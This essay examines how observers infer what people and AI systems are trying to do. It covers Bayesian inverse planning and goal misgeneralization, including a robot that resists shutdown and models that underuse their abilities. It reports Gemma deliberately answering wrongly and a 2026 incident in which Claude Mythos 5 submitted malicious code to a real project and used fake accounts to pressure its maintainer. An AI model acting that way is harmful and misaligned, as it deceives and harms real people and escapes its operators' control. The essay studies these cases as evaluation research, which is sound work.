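Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give a mathematical account of how people infer aims. Someone with a goal plans what to do, and an observer runs this planning in reverse. The observer expects people to plan more or less rationally to achieve their goals, given what they believe, and asks which goal would have made this conduct likely. The calculation uses Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

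P(goal | conduct) ∝ P(conduct | goal) × P(goal)

The probability that a person had a particular goal, given what she did, is proportional to the probability that she would do it if she had that goal, multiplied by how probable the goal was beforehand.

Suppose Tom sees Mary leave her house. He thinks she is going to either the station or the bakery, with equal probability. She turns into Mill Lane, which runs past the station and on to the bakery. The main road is a quicker way to the bakery, but she sometimes takes the lane because it is prettier. Tom thinks the probability that she would take the lane is 0.9 if she is going to the station and 0.3 if she is going to the bakery.

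1. For the station, he multiplies 0.5 by 0.9 and gets 0.45.
2. For the bakery, he multiplies 0.5 by 0.3 and gets 0.15.
3. The two have to add up to 1, so he divides each by their total, 0.60. The station gets 0.75 and the bakery 0.25.

A little way down the lane, Mary finds that roadworks have closed it. She climbs a muddy footpath that comes out by the station. Tom thinks there is a 0.8 probability that she would do this if she were going to the station. If she were going to the bakery, she would almost certainly turn back and use the main road, so he puts the probability of her taking the footpath at 0.1. This time he starts from 0.75 for the station and 0.25 for the bakery. Multiplying gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 for the station and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for the bakery. Dividing 0.60 by the total, 0.625, gives a probability of 0.96 that she is going to the station.

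The answer depends on the probabilities Tom starts with. If he knew that Mary went to the bakery on nine mornings out of ten, he would start with a probability of only 0.1 that she was going to the station. The turn into the lane would raise this to 0.25, and the footpath would raise it to about 0.73. The answer also depends on which goals he has thought of. If Mary is visiting a friend who lives beside the station, he can't learn this from the calculation, because he left that possibility out.

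### Why obstacles are informative

An outcome is good evidence of an aim if it would have been unlikely had the person been aiming at something else. Suppose the lane had been open and Mary had walked down it as far as the station. She would have passed the station on her way to the bakery too, so Tom should still have put the probability that she was going to the station at 0.75. Seeing her get on a train would have been good evidence, because she probably wouldn't have done that if she had been going to the bakery.

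A detour around an obstacle shows what a person was trying to do more often than an outcome does, because people with different aims often do the same thing until something gets in the way, and then tend to act differently. If the man drilling into his wall at seven in the morning wakes the neighbours, we can't tell whether he was trying to. If they sleep through it and he puts up his shelf and goes to make breakfast, waking them was only a side effect he expected. If he looks for a louder way to make noise instead, he was probably trying to wake them.

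How a person responds to an obstacle can also show which of her aims are ends and which are means. On the evening when the bulb was dead, Mary might have gone to look for a new bulb or for a torch. Either way, she had been trying to turn on the light. But if she was content with a torch, she probably wanted the light on only so that she could see where she was going.

Psychologists call reaching the same goal by different routes "equifinality", and *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* lists it among the cues that may help infants recognise a goal in an unfamiliar action. Young children's own behaviour provides this cue. The children in Meltzoff's experiment pulled harder when their hands slipped off the dumbbell, and they stopped when it came apart. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* describes other experiments in which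 children couldn't grip the ends of an oversized dumbbell, so they held one end in both hands, clasped the other between their knees and pulled.

None of this is proof. Someone who gives up at the first obstacle may still have been trying until then, like the man who turned back on his way to the party. People can also fake persistence. The adult in Meltzoff's experiment wasn't trying to press the button, though he missed it in three different places, as someone correcting his aim might. Meltzoff points out in a note that the adult was working for the experiment and intended to give the impression of trying. The children could have found this out from his conduct only by seeing him when he thought nobody was watching.

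### Plans that fail

Tom's calculation assumes that Mary usually picks sensible routes. An observer who assumes this too strictly will take every planning mistake as a sign of some other goal. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, note that some earlier methods assumed that goals were always achievable, and so couldn't infer a likely goal after an irreversible failure.

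In one example, a character in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key to get closer to the gem, when it should have collected two other keys first, and then it can't reach the gem. A perfect planner who wanted the blue gem would never have done this, so an observer who expected perfect planning would have to conclude that the character wanted something else.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suppose instead that planning is difficult. Their agent looks only a limited distance ahead, follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The probability of the conduct given a goal is then a sum over all the plans, good and bad, that someone with that goal might have made. Their method usually can't compute the whole sum, so it keeps a sample of possible goals and plans, drops those that fit the agent's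 movements badly, and extends the rest. In the maze, it correctly identified the blue gem as the goal, although the character never got it. On a variety of problems, it was more accurate than a standard method that didn't model planning this way, and it often needed far less computation.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) adds to the model two other kinds of mistake that people make. An agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, as when somebody who needs baking powder buys baking soda, or it may do something that wasn't in its plan.

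The agents in these models have goals and plans, but the models include no separate event of trying between the plan and the action. This is consistent with the deflationary accounts of Ludwig and Ruben, but it is hardly evidence for them, because a modeller would have good reason to leave tryings out if they exist but don't help to predict what people will do next.

### Bad planning or different wants?

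If people can plan badly, the same behavior can have more than one explanation. Mary may have wanted one thing and planned well, or wanted another and planned badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone can never show which explanation is right. The paper is about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any observer.

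They describe a person with three things. Her *policy*, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. Her *reward function*, R, assigns a number to how much she wants each thing. Her *planner*, p, turns what she wants into what she does, with all her biases and mistakes, so that p(R) = π. The observer can learn her policy by watching, and has to work out her reward function and planner from it. But for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The simplest one produces the policy no matter what she wants.

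Mary flicks the switch when she comes home in the dark, and changes the bulb if it is dead. All of these descriptions fit her:

| What Mary wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To have light | Sensibly |
| To be in the dark | As badly as possible, always doing what will most frustrate her wish |
| Nothing | She would make these movements whatever she wanted |
| To make exactly these movements, for their own sake | Perfectly, without ever looking ahead |

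Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows everything she would do. The detours that were informative in Tom's calculation are part of her policy, and each description accounts for them. Asking her wouldn't help either, since her answer would also be part of the behavior that each description accounts for.

Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a description. By this measure, the second is about as simple as the first, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one for what Mary wants and one for how she plans. The third and fourth are close to the simplest descriptions possible. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only as a conjecture, that a realistic account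 of a person's wants and biases would be much more complex than these. All these comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, since anyone could invent one that made their preferred description very short.

The result explains where Tom's numbers came from. He thought Mary would probably take the lane if she were going to the station because he assumed she chose routes that led where she wanted to go. If he had thought she chose routes that led away from her destination, he might have swapped 0.9 and 0.3, and her turn into the lane would have lowered the probability that she was going to the station to 0.25.

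People do judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. We expect people to prefer light to darkness when they come home, and to choose means that they think will work. We also expect them to make some mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone who fails to achieve an achievable goal need not have wanted to fail. These assumptions aren't the same everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. This is a reason for caution when a jury judges the aims of someone from a very different background.

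The result may threaten judgements about wanting more than judgements about trying. Suppose Mary really wanted to be in the dark but always did what she thought would frustrate that wish. She would flick the switch because she expected it to turn on the light, and would fetch a new bulb if it didn't. It would be strange to say that she was trying to stay in the dark, and Ludwig's principle of least resistance would rule that out. On this description, she was trying to turn on the light without wanting it on, just as the chess player was trying to beat her friend without wanting to win.

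But Tom can't rely on this if Mary's beliefs are also in doubt. Perhaps she flicks the switch because she thinks it darkens the hall, in which case she is trying to darken it and fails every evening. To rule this out, Tom has to assume that Mary notices when the light comes on and learns from it, which is again an assumption about how well she plans.

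## When can an AI system be said to try to do something?

Tom can assume a lot about Mary because he knows what people usually want and how they go about getting it. Observers of an AI system have much less background knowledge. Yet some researchers think the most important thing to know about such a system is what it is trying to do.

In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano called an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. A human assistant who is doing his best may still misunderstand an instruction, or not realise that an action will have a bad side effect. Christiano would call a system aligned even if it made these mistakes while trying to help. Presumably a system could also do everything its operator wanted while trying to do something else, and then it would not be aligned.

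Christiano added that the definition depends on how we describe the aim. Suppose a system thinks its operator likes apples and buys her some, but she prefers oranges. The system was trying to do what she wanted, although buying apples wasn't what she wanted. He admitted that the definition was imprecise. It also leaves open how to find out what a system is trying to do.

### The coin at the end of the level

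An early experiment showed that success can be misleading. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game about running through levels full of obstacles and enemies. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for certain results and adjusts it to earn more reward. They rewarded the agents for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. After training, the agents reached it reliably.

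The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles and dodging enemies. Since they had kept their skills, it is natural to say they had been trying to reach the end all along. Nobody could have discovered this from their successes in training, because the coin was at the end of the level. When the researchers also moved the coin in a small percentage of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

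The agents may not even have been trying to reach the end, since they may only have been moving right whenever they could. Their behavior when the coin was moved is evidence that they weren't trying to get the coin, but it doesn't show which of the other descriptions is correct.

In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed this, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. If a person did this, we might say that collecting keys had changed from a means into an end.

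Later in 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues found something similar in a language model called Gopher. They showed it ten examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which it had to ask the user for their values before working out the answer. When they gave it sums with no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. Asking had helped to get the answer in every example, so no one could tell from the examples whether Gopher would ask only when it needed to.

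### Guaranteeing the outcome

These experiments separate two possible aims by changing the world so that achieving one no longer achieves the other. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to define the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent does something with the intention of causing an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

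Suppose Mary flicks a switch and a light comes on. Now suppose a timer had guaranteed that the light would come on even if she left the switch alone. If leaving it alone would then have been just as good for her, she flicked the switch intending to turn on the light. If the switch also controls a heater and she only wants heat, guaranteeing the light would not make leaving the switch alone just as good for her, but guaranteeing the heat would.

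In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if something else were going to destroy the car, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. This result agrees with the restricted version of the ubiquity thesis, which excludes the chairman's harm to the environment.

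The definition does include means. A robot that fetches coffee may have to get beans, operate an espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. If something else guaranteed that it would stay on, it could skip the last step. So when it resists being switched off, it intends to stay on, although its designers wanted only coffee. This is one reason safety researchers want a definition that covers means.

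Two complications make the full definition longer. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and she wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. Guaranteeing one of them therefore wouldn't make keeping her money just as good, so the definition has to consider all three together. It also has to deal with chance. If a spy sends a false signal to lure a submarine into a minefield, but the signal never arrives and the submarine wanders in anyway, the spy didn't intentionally cause this. Ward and colleagues call each way that chance might turn out a "setting". An agent intends to cause an outcome in a given setting if:

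1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes, and the setting to a set of settings, in which the agent's action causes those outcomes.
2. Guaranteeing that another action would also cause those outcomes in those settings would make it just as good for the agent.
3. No smaller set of outcomes and settings would be enough.

The third condition excludes the newsletter that Alice will receive because she gave, since a guarantee that she would get it even without giving would not add to her reasons for keeping the money.

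Ward and colleagues offer this as an account of intention, and it doesn't quite work as an account of trying. Someone who buys a lottery ticket is trying to win even if her ticket loses. But in that case buying it didn't cause a win, so she fails the first condition. We could repair the account by saying that she is trying to win if she intends to cause a win in at least one setting that she thinks possible.

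The chess player who tries to win only to spare her friend's feelings is a harder case. Even if a win were guaranteed, careless play would still upset her friend, so it wouldn't be just as good for her. So by this definition she doesn't intend to win, although Holguín and Lederman think she is trying to. If they are right, a test for intention could miss some of the things an AI system is trying to do.

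We also need a way to find out what would be just as good for an AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version of their definition that relies only on behaviour. We change what the agent's actions would cause and see whether it behaves differently. They prove that this version gives the same answers as the original if the agent always adapts in the best possible way and changes its behaviour only to gain something. These are strong conditions. An agent that goes on collecting useless keys doesn't adapt well, at least if its goal is to open chests. To say that it adapts perfectly, we would have to suppose that it wants the keys for their own sake. We can't tell from behaviour alone which description to choose, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect.

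### Measuring how far an agent favours an outcome

An agent that plans imperfectly may still make an outcome much more likely than it had to be. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures this in a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. For any outcome and starting state, a computer can work out three probabilities:

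- P_max, the probability of the outcome if the agent did everything it could to bring it about.
- P_min, the probability if the agent did everything it could to avoid it.
- P_agent, the probability given how the agent actually behaves.

The difference P_max − P_min is the "agency" in that state, which is how much the agent could affect the outcome. The "intention quotient" shows where the agent falls between the two extremes:

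intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has knocked over a vase. It could have steered almost anywhere from the doorway, but once it reached the polished floor it mostly slid.

| Place | P_min | P_max | P_agent | Agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Polished floor | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

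We average the quotients, weighting each one by the agency in that place. This gives (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.10) / 0.90, or about 0.68. The polished floor hardly affects the result, because the robot could do little there. The average agency is 0.45.

Cano Córdoba applied the method to a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a wet road, where a parked truck had blocked the view. Under the chosen thresholds, if the average agency was at least 0.5, a quotient of at least 0.75 counted as evidence that the car had acted intentionally, and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence that it hadn't. By this standard, the vacuum cleaner's record is inconclusive. The car's record is also inconclusive, with a quotient of 0.73 and an agency of only 0.18, since even a careful driver might have hit the pedestrian on a slippery road.

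The program then generated similar scenarios in which the car and the pedestrian made the same movements, but the road was drier, the truck was gone or the pedestrian was more or less cautious. With 20 of these added, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the agency to 0.50, just enough for the car's action to count as intentional. That result was correct, because Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it could. In a comparison of three drivers, this one scored 0.86 and a cautious one 0.14. A reckless driver that ignored pedestrians scored 0.53 and was still between the thresholds after 100 scenarios.

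The method separated malice from recklessness, which is encouraging, but the agents were built to be different, and Cano Córdoba acknowledges that a proper validation would compare the scores with people's judgements. The method also needs an accurate model of the surroundings and doesn't account for what the agent believes. A car that misreads 30 as 80 on speed-limit signs will appear to be speeding on purpose, even if it is keeping to the limit it believes applies.

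Side effects are another difficulty. A man who drills into a wall to put up a shelf will have a high quotient for waking the neighbours if drilling is almost as sure to wake them as anything else he could do. Adding scenarios may help here, as it did with the car. In scenarios where the walls are too thick for the drill to wake anyone, a man who only wanted a shelf would still drill, so he would get a low quotient for waking them.

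The quotient is undefined for an attempt at something that can't happen. If Mary's bulb is dead and there is no other way to get the light on, P_max and P_min are both 0, so the quotient is 0 divided by 0, but she is still trying to turn on the light. To tell from her conduct that she is trying, we would have to consider what she would do if the bulb worked, which is close to how Ruben's conditional theory explains trying.

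### Trying and trying hard

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared how well each model performed with how well its abilities would allow it to perform. The tasks required models to gather information, think carefully and carry out plans. The researchers used smaller tasks to measure how well a model could do each part, and estimated how well it would do on the whole task if it fully used these abilities.

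Suppose a model can estimate a block's height accurately by measuring it several times. If it measures each block only once when asked to build the tallest possible tower, it isn't using that ability. Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, failed to use their abilities fully in this way. Each model's shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate it had only a moderate effect. These models are now well out of date, but a more capable model won't necessarily use its abilities more fully, since it also has more ability to use.

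This seems to measure something like effort, which is what a parent means when she tells a bright child "you're not even trying". A weak model that does all it can would get full marks. A low score needn't mean that the model was pursuing a different goal, or even holding back. It may not have applied a skill it has, just as a child who can do long division on a worksheet may not think of using it in a shop. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, used their skills well, but to pursue something their trainers hadn't intended.

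### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

The car that misreads speed limits shows why it matters what a system believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the problem of working out what a system believes is especially serious for language models. They define strategic deception as systematically attempting to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A detector for strategic deception has to learn from clear examples, and we can't label an example without knowing what the model was attempting.

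They compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door open. One way to find out is to see whether it whines just the same when the owner is obviously sceptical. If it does, it probably wasn't thinking about what the owner believed.

We can usually interpret animals because we have a fair idea of what they want, such as food or safety. Smith and colleagues say that knowing any two of beliefs, desires and actions helps us work out the third. With a language model, we often know only the actions. The same answer may come from a model that knows the truth and wants to mislead, or from one that wants to be honest but is mistaken.

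In one example from Smith and colleagues, a user asked Google's model Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question about viruses. He said that the right answer would help him build a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with only one letter. Gemma often gave a wrong answer, which looks like an attempt to deceive him. But in some cases it then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt his plans. Smith and colleagues think the model was probably looking for a compromise between refusing and following the instruction to reply with one letter. They also mention the possibility that it was trying to deceive him but couldn't stop itself from adding the explanation.

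Testing a language model by changing its situation is harder than testing a dog that way, because the change may also affect what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, it usually kept saying so even after they told it to stop role-playing. In more far-fetched scenarios, the same instruction almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed its belief about what it was. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and labeling it a lie would train a lie detector incorrectly.

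Smith and colleagues see some hope for attribution. They suggest that systems that act as well as talk may provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say.

### Replaying an attack

A system of this kind caused an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project,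 then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

It is fairly clear that the model was trying to get the flag, and that getting the maintainer to accept the code was a means to this. But AISI's original technical report, which Willison quotes on his weblog, called it uncertain whether the model thought the maintainer was a real person. If the model thought it was attacking a character in a simulation, we might compare it to someone who fires what he believes is a stage pistol.

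In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI looked into this by replaying the scenario in a simulation. In some replays, its researchers told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise.

1. If the model attacked only because it took the maintainer to be part of the exercise, it should attack less often when told that he is real and uninvolved.
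2. It attacked about as often.
3. So its attacks probably didn't depend on taking him to be part of the exercise.

This applies the method of moving the coin to what the model believed about its target. It shows that the prospect of harming a real person didn't deter the model, just as the prospect of harming the environment didn't deter the chairman. It doesn't show that the model was trying to harm anyone. But the model's conduct was in one respect worse than the chairman's, because its plan required deceiving the maintainer, whereas the harm he caused did nothing for his profits.

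The first step is the weak point, because the model may not have believed what the researchers told it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that it frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. They therefore also asked it directly about the situations they had placed it in. It frequently attacked even in situations where it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

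This is good evidence that the model could recognise the danger, but weaker evidence that it did so while attacking. Smith and colleagues warn that a language model's beliefs may change with the context, and a direct question is a different context. The bad justifications might be excuses for something the model was going to do anyway, or sincere but badly reasoned. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right on either explanation, because a model that so easily persuades itself that real people are simulated is dangerous even if it would never knowingly hurt anyone.

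Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Replaying the scenario can't easily settle this, because the model may recognise the replay as a test.

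### Do such systems have aims at all?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to ask what an AI system is trying to do. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, thinks it is a mistake to say that AI systems act or decide. In Rehak's view, agency requires, among other things, an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation and a moment of conscious decision. Rehak holds that AI systems have none of these, because people set their goals from outside, and that talking as if they did distracts us from the companies responsible.

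The point about responsibility is good, but the argument about goals isn't convincing. People often get their aims from others, and a patient who raises her hand because a surgeon asks her to is still trying to raise it. Developers also don't simply set a system's goals. The CoinRun agents' trainers rewarded them for reaching the coin, but the trained agents ran past it.

The claim about internal representations is also too strong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when researchers altered that representation. As for conscious decisions, Mary probably doesn't make one when she flicks the switch, though she flicks it on purpose.

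Freire and colleagues are more cautious than Rehak, but they too find no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality that people attribute to them. They point out that people readily see pursuit and escape in a film of moving triangles and circles. So although we would naturally say that an AI system "was trying to reach the end of the level", that is very little evidence that it was.

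Freire and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that we can often predict a chess program best by treating it as if it wanted to protect its queen. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps us predict what the system does. Freire and colleagues hold that the prediction can be useful without showing what the system is really like. More experiments like AISI's wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because both sides can accept every prediction.

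Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, suggest that regulators can do without answering this question. They propose scoring systems from 0 to 4 on foresight, purpose, volition, commitment over time and coherence, averaging the scores, and supervising higher-scoring systems more closely. They estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little oversight would score about 3. Nobody has validated the scale yet. It would also measure only how persistently and coherently a system pursues its goals, and would not identify those goals.

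Hornsby and O'Shaughnessy made their claims about people, so anything we conclude from them about machines is our own inference. A replay that shows which facts an agent's behavior depends on gives no evidence of an inner event like the one O'Shaughnessy called trying. It also doesn't support Hornsby's identity claim, since the CoinRun agents would have run past the coin whether or not their running was the same event as a try.

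Ludwig's and Ruben's deflationary accounts both explain trying in terms of intention or intentional action, so they may be harder to extend to machines than they seem. On either account, someone who denies that AI systems have intentions can't say that these systems try to do things. Holguín and Lederman separate trying from intending, which may make it easier to say that a machine tries to do something.

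People also use "try" more loosely, as the uncle at the zoo did when he shouted that a bear was trying to eat a smartphone. In this loose sense, the CoinRun agents were trying to reach the end of the level. But Christiano's definition seems to need more, because an aligned system has to be trying to do what its operator wants under that description, as the system that bought apples was. An agent that had learned to go for the coin wherever it was would have been trying to do the thing its trainers wanted, but it wouldn't have been aligned in Christiano's sense, because it would have had no idea that they wanted anything.
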